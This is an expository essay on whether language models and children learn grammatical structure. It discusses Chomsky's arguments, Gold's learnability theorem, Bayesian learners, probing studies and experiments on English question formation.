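Probabilities also let a grammar rank the possible readings of a sentence, which plain rules cannot do. Abney (1996), in *Statistical Methods and Linguistics*, points out that ordinary grammars make almost every sentence ambiguous. "John saw Mary" could be a noun phrase about a Mary associated with a kind of saw called a John saw, just as "Typhoid Mary" is a Mary associated with typhoid. Rules that forbid such structures also forbid sentences that people really write. A grammar with weights can allow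 the absurd reading and still rank it far below the obvious one. Abney describes such grammars as a supplement to the usual rules, not a rejection of them.

Geman and Johnson write that linguists largely ignored probabilistic grammars, and that Chomsky's observations about finite-state machines had the "perhaps unintended" effect of discouraging research on statistical methods in linguistics.

### Do neural networks share the fault?

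Taken literally, the theorem applies to every physical device. Computers and brains have finite memory, so neither can handle nesting of unlimited depth. The important difference between devices is how they organise their states. A finite-state grammar needs a separate entry for each of the million or so states that twenty levels of nesting require. A device that stores each open "if" or "either" in its own unit of memory needs only twenty yes-or-no units, which together have over a million possible settings. A neural network could in principle use the numbers inside it as such units.

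The language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers, each combining information from different positions in the text. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies which languages an idealised transformer can recognise, meaning it can decide whether any given string belongs to the language. The idealised network can count symbols and compare the counts, so it can check whether any string has equal numbers of a's and b's, which no finite-state device can do.

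Assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise certain finite-state languages. Transformers can nevertheless do some of what phrase-structure grammars do and finite-state devices cannot. They therefore do not fit neatly into Chomsky's ordering, in which phrase-structure grammars can do everything that finite-state devices can and more.

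Jerad and colleagues prove that two additions remove the limit for all languages that context-free grammars (phrase-structure grammars like the one above) can generate. The network must repeat some of its layers, with the number of repetitions growing like the logarithm of the text's length, and it needs blank symbols at the end of the text as extra working space. The number of blanks grows with the sixth power of the length, so a 20-word sentence needs on the order of 64 million. If no string of the language has more than one structure, which is not true of English, the third power is enough, or about 8,000 blanks, with somewhat more repetition.

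These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them, so Jerad and colleagues also trained networks. Those with repeated layers and extra space often did better than ordinary ones, and the largest gains, of 4 to 8 percentage points, were on harder languages. One of these languages consists of palindromes, much like the mirror-image strings in Chomsky's 1956 note. Another consists of nested brackets of two types, which is the pattern of "if ... then" and "either ... or" without the words in between.

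Languages with a limit on nesting are a fairer comparison with people. Most people can follow "The cat the dog chased ran" but not "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which has only three levels. Chomsky objected that a finite-state grammar with a depth limit would be huge, but a network need not be. According to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026), it is well established that deep networks can represent hierarchical functions with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow ones.

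If limited memory explains why people cannot follow deeply nested sentences despite knowing the rules, then critics cannot infer from a network's trouble with the same sentences that it lacks the rules. Examining the network's internal workings gives better evidence of whether it has them.

One way to do this is probing. A transformer represents each word in a sentence as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for a simple transformation of this space that would make the distance between two words match the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The keys in the car are old", for example, "keys" should end up closer to "are" than "car" does, although "car" is next to the verb. From these distances they recovered most of the links in the trees of new sentences, many more than when the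 layer that combined the words had random weights.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also use intervention, changing the network's internal numbers while it runs and observing the effect on its predictions. In 2021, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. They altered its internal numbers so that a word counted as inside or outside a relative clause, such as "that the dog chased". BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs shifted as expected from English grammar, and a change derived from one type of relative clause carried over considerably to other types. So BERT was using information about where clauses begin and end.

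Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, cites an experiment by Liu, Xiang and Ding, who showed people and language models one example of deleting words from a sentence and asked them to do the same to another. Both tended to delete whole phrases rather than strings of words that cut across phrases. The researchers could reconstruct the sentences' tree structure from the deletions alone.

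None of this establishes that neural networks contain the grammar linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald, who think the evidence for hierarchical structure is strong, concede that the structures inside the models can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's seem to. But a model that used only nearby words would not represent clause boundaries. The section on question formation discusses whether networks also learn such structure from the amount of speech a child hears.

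### The String Statistics Strawman

The old argument about word chains returned in 2025, when Futrell and Mahowald argued in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that language models can tell linguists something about structure, processing and learning without replacing linguistic theory. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) rejected each of their arguments in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They see nothing new in the models, which they compare to the mathematician Andrey Markov's 1913 count of how vowels and consonants alternate in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. They regard both as probabilistic analyses, with today's models applied to "flattened" strings of words. Human language, they argue, relies instead on a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures.

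In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald call this reasoning the "String Statistics Strawman" because it treats a modern language model as an oversized word chain. They compare it to citing the Wright brothers' first flights as evidence that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. They argue that a system trained on strings may represent more than strings, and note that even Minimalist Grammars, which formalise Chomsky's own later theory, have probabilistic versions.

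They are right on this point, as the two-rule grammar above shows. Bolhuis and colleagues assert that probability and recursion are opposites but do not explain why a system could not have both.

Their other arguments do not depend on that claim. They say that children build structures for which they have heard no relevant examples, that children pass through stages unlike anything in a model's training, and that the models cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones, which a later section examines. They also contrast the brain's power consumption, about 20 watts, with the 70 megawatts that one company reportedly needed to run 100,000 chips. This difference in efficiency does not bear on whether the trained network represents phrases.

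### Dogs, glarts and a missing verb

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked a model about nested sentences more directly. They used o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, at its "high" setting. The model correctly handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which has the same structure as the sentence about dogs and cats above, with "dog" also serving as a verb meaning "follow". They then asked it to pretend that "glart" was both a kind of alien and a verb meaning "please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" would be grammatical on the same pattern, but the model also accepted this string with one extra "glarts" at the end, and later with three.

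They also tested "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". The sentence has three subjects but only two verbs, so it lacks a verb for what the nurse did to the doctor. The model accepted the sentence. When the researchers asked for a tree diagram, the model added a second "met".

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the model cannot generalise basic phrase-structure rules and relies on the statistics of words instead. The evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. They ran each prompt only a few times, and acknowledge that the sample was small, that they had no human scores for comparison, and that the poor diagrams might reflect a difficulty with drawing. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, and the published title extends the claim to ChatGPT.

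The model did better on their 16 test sentences than the title suggests. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences, but also three of the five grammatical ones. One of these was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot. Many English speakers would probably reject it too.

Critics mostly object to testing models with explicit questions about grammar. Lupyan calls it absurd to infer from a failed tree diagram that a model lacks linguistic structure, since his five-year-old uses language very well but cannot draw such a diagram or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. Futrell and Mahowald say that even they, as professional linguists, were unsure how to answer a "glart" question, because the prompt doesn't make clear whether the verb takes an object or which of the two parties is its subject. They add that a model may use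 one system to answer questions about grammar and a different one to produce ordinary text.

Lupyan reports some evidence for such a separation. Models trained only to predict text assign sensible probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but they seem unable to answer questions about grammaticality. In his preliminary tests, they could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write ungrammatical ones on request. They gained this ability after further training on a small set of instructions and answers that contained no judgments about grammar. So little training is unlikely to have taught the models English syntax, so they had probably learned much of it before they could answer questions about it.

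Claude Opus 4.6 later solved a related "glart" puzzle, but not the one that o3-mini failed. The string that Futrell and Mahowald quote, "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts", is not in the published paper, so Claude's success does not quite settle the original test either.

The sentence about the doctor is the fairest of these tests because it requires only a judgment of whether an English sentence is acceptable, with no invented words. But English readers can also overlook a missing verb in sentences nested this deeply, and they often find the faulty version no worse than the complete one. Without human scores for the same sentence, the model's mistake could mean either that it lacks the rule or that it loses track of the nesting much as people do.

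## Gold's theorem and the billion parameters

A neural network that can represent nested sentences still has to learn from examples which sentences its language allows. Two arguments from the 1960s imply that no learner can do this unless something limits it in advance. In 1963, Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller argued that childhood is too short to learn all the numbers a statistical model needs. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about which classes of languages a learner can learn from examples alone.

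### Identification in the limit

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from one language, which Gold called a text. The strings can come in any order and repeat, but every string in the language must appear at least once. After each string, the learner guesses the language. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. To learn a class of languages, it must identify every language in the class from every text for that language.

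The class of all finite languages is learnable. The learner can guess after each string that the language consists of exactly the strings it has received so far. Eventually it will have received them all, and from then on its guess will be correct.

Adding a single infinite language to the class of all finite languages makes the class unlearnable. Suppose the added language is a, aa, aaa and so on, and that a learner identifies every finite language. An adversary repeats a until the learner guesses the language that contains only a. The learner must eventually do this, because a repeated forever is a text for that language. The adversary then repeats aa until the learner guesses the language that contains only a and aa, then does the same with aaa, and so on. The whole sequence contains every string of the infinite language, so it is a text for that language, but the learner changes its guess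 at every stage and never settles on one.

*Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz 2004) illustrates this with two imaginary learners. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits, so she never identifies an infinite language. Bold Bonnie sometimes jumps to an infinite language, and if the true language is a finite part of the one she guessed, no later string can show her the mistake. Every learning strategy has one of these two problems.

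The finite-state languages include all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so they are not learnable in Gold's sense, and neither are the context-free languages. Learnability depends on how the languages in a class overlap, not on how complicated each one is. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) corrects several authors who thought otherwise, pointing out that a class with only one language is trivially learnable because the learner can always guess that language. Dana Angluin worked out the exact condition for learnability. Each language in the class needs a finite set of telltale strings, and no smaller language in the class that lies inside it may contain them all. The infinite language in Gold's class has no such set, because any finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class.

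### From the theorem to innate grammar

Many cognitive scientists took the theorem as support for innate knowledge of language. According to Johnson, the argument runs roughly as follows. Children hear sentences of their language, but nobody gives them a list of ungrammatical ones. If they considered every possible language, Gold's theorem would make learning impossible. Since they do learn, something must restrict the languages they consider, and because they need the restriction so early, it must be innate.

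This argument depends on the learner receiving no ungrammatical examples. Gold also proved that a learner who receives every string, labelled as inside or outside the language, can identify far larger classes, including all the context-free languages.

The argument also depends on Gold's standard of success. The learner must find exactly the right language, for every language in the class, even when an adversary chooses the examples, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

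### Chance instead of an adversary

James Horning's Stanford dissertation, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), replaced the adversary with random sampling. Horning assumed that a grammar produces its sentences with certain probabilities and that the examples are a random sample of them. His learner starts with a probability for each grammar, called a prior, and updates it by Bayes' theorem. Each grammar's new probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability that the grammar gives to the examples.

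To see why this helps, suppose the infinite language produces a with probability 1/2, aa with probability 1/4, aaa with probability 1/8 and so on. Each finite rival contains the same strings up to some maximum length, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. The learner assigns prior probability 1/2 to the infinite language, 1/4 to the rival that stops at length one, 1/8 to the rival that stops at length two, and so on.

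If the learner hears 50 strings and none is longer than aaa, each is 8/7 times as probable under the rival that stops at three letters as under the infinite language. Over 50 strings this multiplies to a factor of about 794. The prior favoured the infinite language by 8 to 1, so the rival is now about 99 times as probable as the infinite language. If the learner instead hears 1,000 strings and the longest has ten letters, which is about what the infinite language would produce, the rival that stops at ten fits only about 2.7 times better. Its prior was 1,024 times lower, so the infinite language is about 385 times as probable as this rival.

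The same learner can therefore identify both the finite languages and the infinite one. Gold's adversarial texts still exist, but the chance that a random source produces one is zero. Norvig cites Horning for the proof that probabilistic context-free grammars are learnable.

In this setting, the learner can treat the absence of a sentence as evidence. A learner in Gold's setting cannot, because an adversary may withhold any sentence for as long as he likes. Scholz objects that a learner who treats absence as a ban would wrongly conclude that grammar forbids "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause if they had never heard the two together. A probabilistic learner avoids this mistake if it expects the combination to be rare even when grammar allows it.

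Later work also relaxed the requirement that the learner find the exact answer. In "probably approximately correct" learning, the learner only has to come close with high probability.

Horning did not claim to have explained how children learn. He wrote that natural languages are much richer than the ones he studied, and he doubted that context-free grammars were adequate for them. His learner also needs a prior that favours simpler grammars. Without one, it could always prefer the finite language that contains exactly the strings it has heard, as Connie does. Escaping Gold's theorem therefore still requires something built in, but this can be a preference among grammars instead of a ban on some of them.

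Johnson rejects the argument for innateness without relying on probability. He distinguishes languages that are identifiable in Gold's sense from those that are acquirable, meaning that almost any normal child in almost any normal setting learns the language, or something close enough to it, within a few years. Neither property implies the other. If Gold's learner had a deadline, it could not learn even a class of two overlapping languages, because the adversary could use only their shared sentences until the deadline passed. A class can also be acquirable even though every learner would fail on some bizarre text, because children never hear such texts. We know that human languages are acquirable, but the theorem concerns identifiability.

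This objection seems decisive against using Gold's theorem to prove that grammar is innate. It doesn't affect the poverty of the stimulus argument, because that argument is about what children actually hear.

### Did Chomsky rely on Gold?

Norvig attributes to Chomsky the claim that statistical models "have been proven incapable of learning language", and answers it by discussing Gold's theorem. But Chomsky made his case for innate structure in *Aspects* two years before Gold's paper appeared, and he played down the theorem's importance when others raised it.

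The psycholinguist Willem Levelt applied Gold's theorem to Chomsky's own theory. In *On Learnability* (1979), he recalls that linguists and psycholinguists at first ignored Gold's paper. In a 1972 review, he combined Gold's result with a proof by Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie that grammars of the kind in *Aspects* can generate every language whose sentences a computer program could list. Gold had shown that this class of languages is unlearnable, so Levelt suggested that the grammars might have to be less powerful.

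Chomsky replied that the power of the grammars did not matter. Universal grammar might provide "exactly 83 possible grammars", however powerful, and a child could choose among them from finite data. He was right, at least in Gold's terms. Any finite class of languages meets Angluin's condition for learnability, because one telltale string is enough to rule out each smaller language in the class. Levelt did not accept that this made power and learnability unrelated.

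In 1986, Chomsky also warned against relying on results from Gold's model, because they concern sets of sentences and not the grammars in speakers' minds. Johnson thinks this criticism is mistaken, since one can interpret a learner's guesses as states of the mind. But Chomsky's warning makes it hard to see him as relying on the theorem. According to Scholz, Chomsky even rejected one of Gold's assumptions in his later theory, in which children set a limited number of grammatical switches instead of testing hypotheses.

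### Ten parameters a second

Chomsky did make the argument about parameters, the numbers a model has to learn. He and Miller wrote that "we cannot seriously propose" that a child learns a billion parameters in a childhood of only a hundred million seconds. A hundred million seconds is about three years and two months, so the child would have to learn ten parameters every second, including during sleep.

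A word-chain model easily reaches this size. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and two preceding words as context, there are 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 combinations, or a billion. With 100,000 words there are a quadrillion, which would mean learning ten million parameters a second.

*On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* replies that nobody proposes learning the parameters one at a time. Smoothing sets huge numbers of them at once, and word classes, as in Pereira's model, let one sentence provide evidence about many word pairs. Training a neural network typically adjusts all its weights at every step. Norvig adds, without giving a count, that adults seem to know billions of facts about their language, such as that an important football match is called "the big game" and not "the large game".

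The arithmetic therefore does not show that learning a billion parameters takes too long, but a child or a network might still have too little data to determine them. If a model has more parameters than examples, many settings usually fit the examples perfectly, and most of them may fail on new examples. Statisticians long expected such models to generalise badly.

Neural networks often generalise well anyway, and a model with two parameters and one training example shows how this can happen. The model predicts a number y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and y = 5. The weights (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1) all fit, as do infinitely many others. The standard training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its input. If both weights start at zero, w₁ always changes twice as much as w₂, so training ends at (2, 1). The preference for these weights comes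 from the training method, since the others fit the example equally well. More data can still change the result. Adding a second example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 2.5 would move the weights to (2.5, 0).

This preference is a soft inductive bias, since enough evidence can overcome it. In Bayesian terms, a hard limit is a prior of zero, which no data can raise. A grammar with a prior of 1% can overtake a rival with a prior of 99% after seven sentences if each sentence is twice as probable under the first grammar as under the rival.

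The training method is only one source of soft biases in large networks, and researchers still disagree about which sources matter most. But hard limits are not the main reason these networks generalise. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, which the networks memorised perfectly. Networks of the same design generalised well when trained on correct labels, even though they were capable of memorising random ones. Futrell and Mahowald, who cite this work, say the result surprised even learning theorists, although existing theories have since explained it.

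In Gold's setting, soft biases don't help, because the adversary defeats every learner whatever its biases. They matter when the examples are a random sample, as in Horning's setting. This weakens the case for a universal grammar that strictly excludes some languages, though the large language models that learn without one are trained on far more text than any child hears.

### Building in a prior

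If children learn quickly because of a built-in prior, giving a network a similar prior should reduce the data it needs. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. Their prior came from a Bayesian learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which describes artificial languages by combining a few operations, such as "one or more copies of" and "either of these". Languages that need fewer operations have a higher prior probability.

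They transferred this preference to a network by meta-learning, which means training it to learn. In each of 25,000 rounds, they drew an artificial language at random from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. The network was an LSTM, a design that predates the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory after each one.

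On 56 artificial languages, the resulting network learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner. The same architecture with random starting weights needed about ten times as many.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They compared the networks by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The network with the prior scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, while a smoothed word-chain model scored 24.4. The prior helped more with some smaller samples of the same speech. It also helped with deeply nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

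The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in reply, in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), that the simulations do not support the result. He agreed that it would be important if correct, because it would suggest that language models given something like a universal grammar can serve as models of children. Bowers and Mitchell say in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that the method does not make language models much more data-efficient.

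For English, the main result supports Bowers, since the two perplexities differ by less than half a percent. McCoy and Griffiths respond that a prior matters least when data are plentiful, which is reasonable and fits their better results with smaller samples. But those gains varied considerably with network size, and none approached the tenfold saving on artificial languages. Their prior is also a poor test of Chomsky's proposal, because its operations come mostly from regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text, and it contains nothing about noun phrases, verbs or questions.

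It is also unclear whether the network acquired a prior at all. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* that meta-learning gave it only a good starting point. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each small sample for at most 15 passes. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it fitted its examples better but new strings worse. A Bayesian learner would normally resist such overfitting.

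They also tested it on the language of n a's followed by n b's, which no finite-state device can generate. After 1,000 examples, none with n above 16, the network had a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, and with 100,000 examples only up to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for every n. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue that meta-learning teaches a network useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, instead of a preference for simple languages. An approximate counter would explain why the network got well past its longest example and then failed.

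## Question formation

The best-known example of the poverty of the stimulus is how English speakers turn statements into yes/no questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?", which suggests the simple rule of moving the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "has") to the front. But "The man who is tall is happy" has two auxiliaries, and moving the first gives "Is the man who tall is happy?" English speakers instead say "Is the man who is tall happy?"

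Moving the last auxiliary would work here, but it fails for "The man is happy that she is here". The rule that always works is to move the main auxiliary, which follows the whole subject, however long the subject is. In the longer sentence, the subject is "the man who is tall". Linguists call this structure dependence, meaning that grammatical rules refer to phrases and their nesting rather than to counted word positions. Below, "the linear rule" refers to moving the first auxiliary and "the structural rule" to moving the main one.

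### The argument in steps

Applied to questions, the poverty of the stimulus argument runs as follows:

1. Adult English speakers follow the structural rule.
2. Almost every question a child hears fits the linear rule equally well, because few questions have an auxiliary inside the subject.
3. Adults do not tell children which questions would be ungrammatical.
4. Children nevertheless arrive at the structural rule, and they do so early.
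5. So something other than the questions they hear must lead them to it.
6. That something is innate knowledge specific to language.

The linear rule is one of several wrong rules that fit simple questions. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, list others, including a rule that moves the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. In "The boy is happy", the auxiliary is the third word, so this rule produces the correct question. Nobody thinks children consider it, but a learner with no preferences among rules would have to.

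Step 6 does not follow from step 5 alone. According to Pearl (2021), calling the stimulus poor just means that the child faces an induction problem, which does not settle what solves it. The solution could be an innate bias of either kind, or evidence from sentences that are not questions.

### What children do

Chomsky called structure dependence part of an "innate schematism" that the mind applies to experience. If he was right, children should never try the linear rule. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested this on thirty children aged three to five. An experimenter gave instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and the child put the question to Jabba, a toy. The instruction used the word order of a statement, so the child had to work out which auxiliary to move.

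According to Legate and Yang, no child said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as the linear rule would produce, though the children made many other mistakes. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* that children up to four years and seven months old got 38% correct, and older children got 80%.

A typical mistake was to repeat the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" This fits the structural rule if the child copied the main auxiliary to the front without deleting the original. It fits the linear rule equally well if the child copied the first auxiliary, since both are "is". A statement with different auxiliaries would distinguish these explanations. From "The boy who is watching can sing", a child who copies the main auxiliary would say "Can the boy who is watching can sing?",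 and one who copies the first would say "Is the boy who is watching can sing?" Crain and Nakayama examined the children's errors in a second experiment. In a third, they tested whether children rely on the subject's meaning instead of its structure, and found that meaning made no difference. They concluded that children "unerringly hypothesize structure-dependent rules".

Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, objected that a child could avoid the crucial error without knowing any rule about phrases, because "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" contains the words "who smoking", which English speakers almost never say. Small neural networks that learn which words tend to follow which also avoid the error. In new experiments by Ambridge and colleagues, children occasionally made linear errors, and even six- and seven-year-olds got only about 65%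 of complex questions right. "Unerringly" is therefore too strong. But linear errors are very rare in children's speech, so any account of how children learn questions has to explain why they favour the structural rule so strongly.

### How often children hear a deciding question

Step 2 is a claim about frequency, so researchers can check it by counting. A question distinguishes between the rules if its subject contains an auxiliary. This includes questions other than yes/no questions, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?", where the "is" in "where's" has moved past a subject that contains "was".

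Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, found five deciding questions among the first 500 questions they examined in the Wall Street Journal. Because children don't learn English from that newspaper, they also cited three from a single recorded session with a child called Nina. They estimated that 0.1% to 1% of the sentences children hear are deciding questions.

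Legate and Yang replied that the session was the richest of Nina's 56, and they counted the deciding questions in all 56. Adults said 46,499 sentences to her, of which 14 were deciding questions. A second child, Adam, heard four in 20,372 sentences. All 18 began with a question word such as "where" or "what". None of the 66,871 sentences was a question of the textbook kind, "Is the man who is tall happy?" Brian MacWhinney later searched about three million child-directed utterances and found one such question.

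To decide whether 14 sentences are enough, Legate and Yang looked at another problem that children solve at about the same age. English-speaking children often leave out subjects until they are about three. Sentences with a meaningless "there", such as "There is a cat", should teach them that English requires a subject, and these made up about 1.2% of the sentences in a sample of adult speech. Dutch and German children learn where the verb goes at about the same age, also from evidence that makes up about 1.2% of what they hear. Legate and Yang concluded that a child needs about this much evidence to settle a two-way choice by the age of three, and that deciding questions are 40 times too rare.

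The 40-fold gap is correct if both percentages are shares of all sentences, since 14 of 46,499 sentences is 0.03%. Legate and Yang's published figure of 0.068% is the share of Nina's questions, which would make the gap only about 18-fold. On either measure, the evidence is under 0.1%.

Deciding questions are rare, but children do hear them. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put a child's input at no more than about ten million words a year. Sentences spoken to children average about five words, so this is up to two million sentences. If Nina and Adam are typical, about 540 of them would be deciding questions. That is a lot of examples for a learner who already leans towards the structural rule, but perhaps too few for one who leans the other way. In a wider mixture that included film subtitles and books, Yang and colleagues found a rate of 0.22%,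 which would be several thousand a year.

Legate and Yang's comparison also assumes that children learn about questions only from questions. A child who has learned from other sentences that "the man who is tall" is a unit, which "he" can replace, may need very few examples to learn that an auxiliary moves past it. Legate and Yang think the comparison must hold in any adequate model of learning, but it probably doesn't hold for a learner that applies what it learns from one construction to another. Since 2005, several groups have built such learners to test whether they need an innate preference for structure.

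### Learning the rule without building it in

In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen trained word-chain models on speech to young children, then compared the probabilities the models gave to correct and incorrect questions. The correct question nearly always had the higher probability. The standard example shows why. "Is the man who tall is happy?" contains "who tall", which is very rare, whereas the correct question contains "who is", which is very common.

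Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed in 2008 that this success depended on the coincidence that English uses "who" both to ask questions and to introduce relative clauses. Children hear "who is" mainly in questions such as "Who is that?" When the model had to treat the two uses of "who" as different words, most of its advantage disappeared. The model, which had no rule for forming questions, also did badly on other types of relative clause.

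Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier compared whole grammars in 2011. They replaced the words in a collection of child-directed speech with their parts of speech and calculated which type of grammar best combined simplicity with fit to the data, much as Horning's learner does. Phrase-structure grammars scored better than finite-state ones. On this account, a child could adopt phrases because they make the language as a whole easier to describe, without needing to hear a deciding question. The learner had phrase-structure grammars available from the start but no built-in preference for them. Robert Berwick, Chomsky and colleagues correctly objected in the same year that a grammar with phrases could still have a linear rule for questions, so choosing such a grammar solves only part of the problem.

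Neural networks offered a more direct test. The usual design, which Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen introduced in 2018, uses an artificial set of simple English sentences. Researchers train a network to turn statements into questions, using only questions that fit both rules. They also train it to copy statements, including some with a relative clause in the subject, so that such sentences are not new to it when they test it on turning them into questions. The auxiliary it puts first shows which rule it has learned.

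Some networks in the 2018 study chose the structural rule. However, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) made a broader comparison and found that almost every detail of a network's design affected its choice, including details with no obvious connection to sentence structure. Only networks designed to process sentences as trees consistently favoured the structural rule, both for questions and for changing the tense of verbs. Such networks are given the phrases instead of having to learn them, so this seemed to support Chomsky.

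Artificial sentences lack most of what a child could learn from, so Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on real speech to American children. They removed what the children said, which left 9.6 million words, and used 90% of these for training. Both kinds of network learned to predict the next word clearly better than a word-chain model with smoothing.

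For the test, the researchers took statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try" and made six questions from each. They put either "has" or "did" at the front, then deleted the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from the rest of the sentence. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", but the networks most often preferred "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" Even counting questions that repeat the main auxiliary, as children's often do, only 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers' fitted a purely structural rule, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.

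Next, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions taken from the same speech. The networks chose the right first word for almost every ordinary question. When the linear and structural rules gave different answers, the networks followed the linear rule more often. For some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule and put the same word first wherever it stood in the statement. Training the networks first to predict all the words in the collection helped the LSTMs a little but made the transformers worse.

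Yedetore and colleagues infer that a learner probably needs a built-in bias towards structure. They reason that if child-directed speech contained clear evidence for the structural rule, the best general learners available would have found it. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that it isn't proof, because other general learners might do better. The networks also saw only text, whereas children hear intonation, see what people are talking about and usually know what the speaker wants. Any of these might help children work out which words form phrases.

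### Predicting every word

The training task turned out to be one reason for the earlier failures. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained small transformers in several ways on the artificial data from which earlier networks had learned the linear rule. Earlier studies had used sequence-to-sequence training, which scores a network only on the question it produces. Language-model training scores it on every word, including those in the statement. For the example "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the network has to predict 21 items instead of ten.

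This change had a large effect. A network following the linear rule would get 0% of the deciding questions right, and one following the structural rule would get 100%. Transformers trained as language models averaged about 75% over five runs. Some of these runs reached 100%, but no run with sequence-to-sequence training did. Recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, showed the same difference. Language-model training also worked best overall across four other tasks, such as forming German questions and turning active sentences into passive ones.

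The networks handled ordinary questions perfectly long before they got the deciding ones right. This fits a 2023 finding by Shikhar Murty and colleagues that transformers can switch to the structural rule if training continues well after they have mastered ordinary questions. To see what happened in between, Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of a network's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. At a stage when the whole network got 30% of the deciding questions right, it got 100% with one selection of heads left on and 0% with another, so it contained both rules at once. Both remained for most of the training, even as the network's answers moved towards the structural rule.

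Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a network may learn the structural rule, even though the linear one looks simpler, if it has to account for every word. A phrase-structure grammar can describe "my zebra by the yak" once and reuse the description wherever a noun phrase can occur, while a finite-state grammar has to describe it again for each position. They tested this on a simpler task, choosing between "swim" and "swims" after a phrase such as "my zebra by the yaks". Transformers learned the structural rule when the phrase-structure grammar gave the better balance of simplicity and fit, but not in a case where the finite-state grammar did.

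This is good evidence that a preference for structure can come from the general task of predicting words, without anyone building phrases into the network. It does not show that children could learn the rule this way. The artificial sentences come from a small grammar and are unusually tidy, and when Yedetore and colleagues trained networks to predict every word of real speech, the networks preferred the linear questions.

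Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, suggest that patterns of word co-occurrence in real speech might help with verb agreement, where a learner also has to choose between a structural and a linear rule. "The dog on the couch barks" does not show whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun, because both are singular. But dogs bark and couches don't, so a learner who tracks which words occur together has a reason to connect "barks" with "dog".

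Hobbs and McCoy trained small transformers on 12,000 artificial sentences, all of which fit both rules. They varied how predictable each verb's subject was. If a verb always had the same subject, the networks could memorise the pairs without learning a rule. If all subjects were equally likely, the words didn't help identify the subject. In between, the networks learned the structural rule, and they did best when a verb's most common subject was about 2.6 times as frequent as its second most common. The verbs in child-directed speech fall within the range that worked. This helps to explain how sentences that fit both rules can still lead a learner to one of them, although nobody has yet shown this effect for questions.

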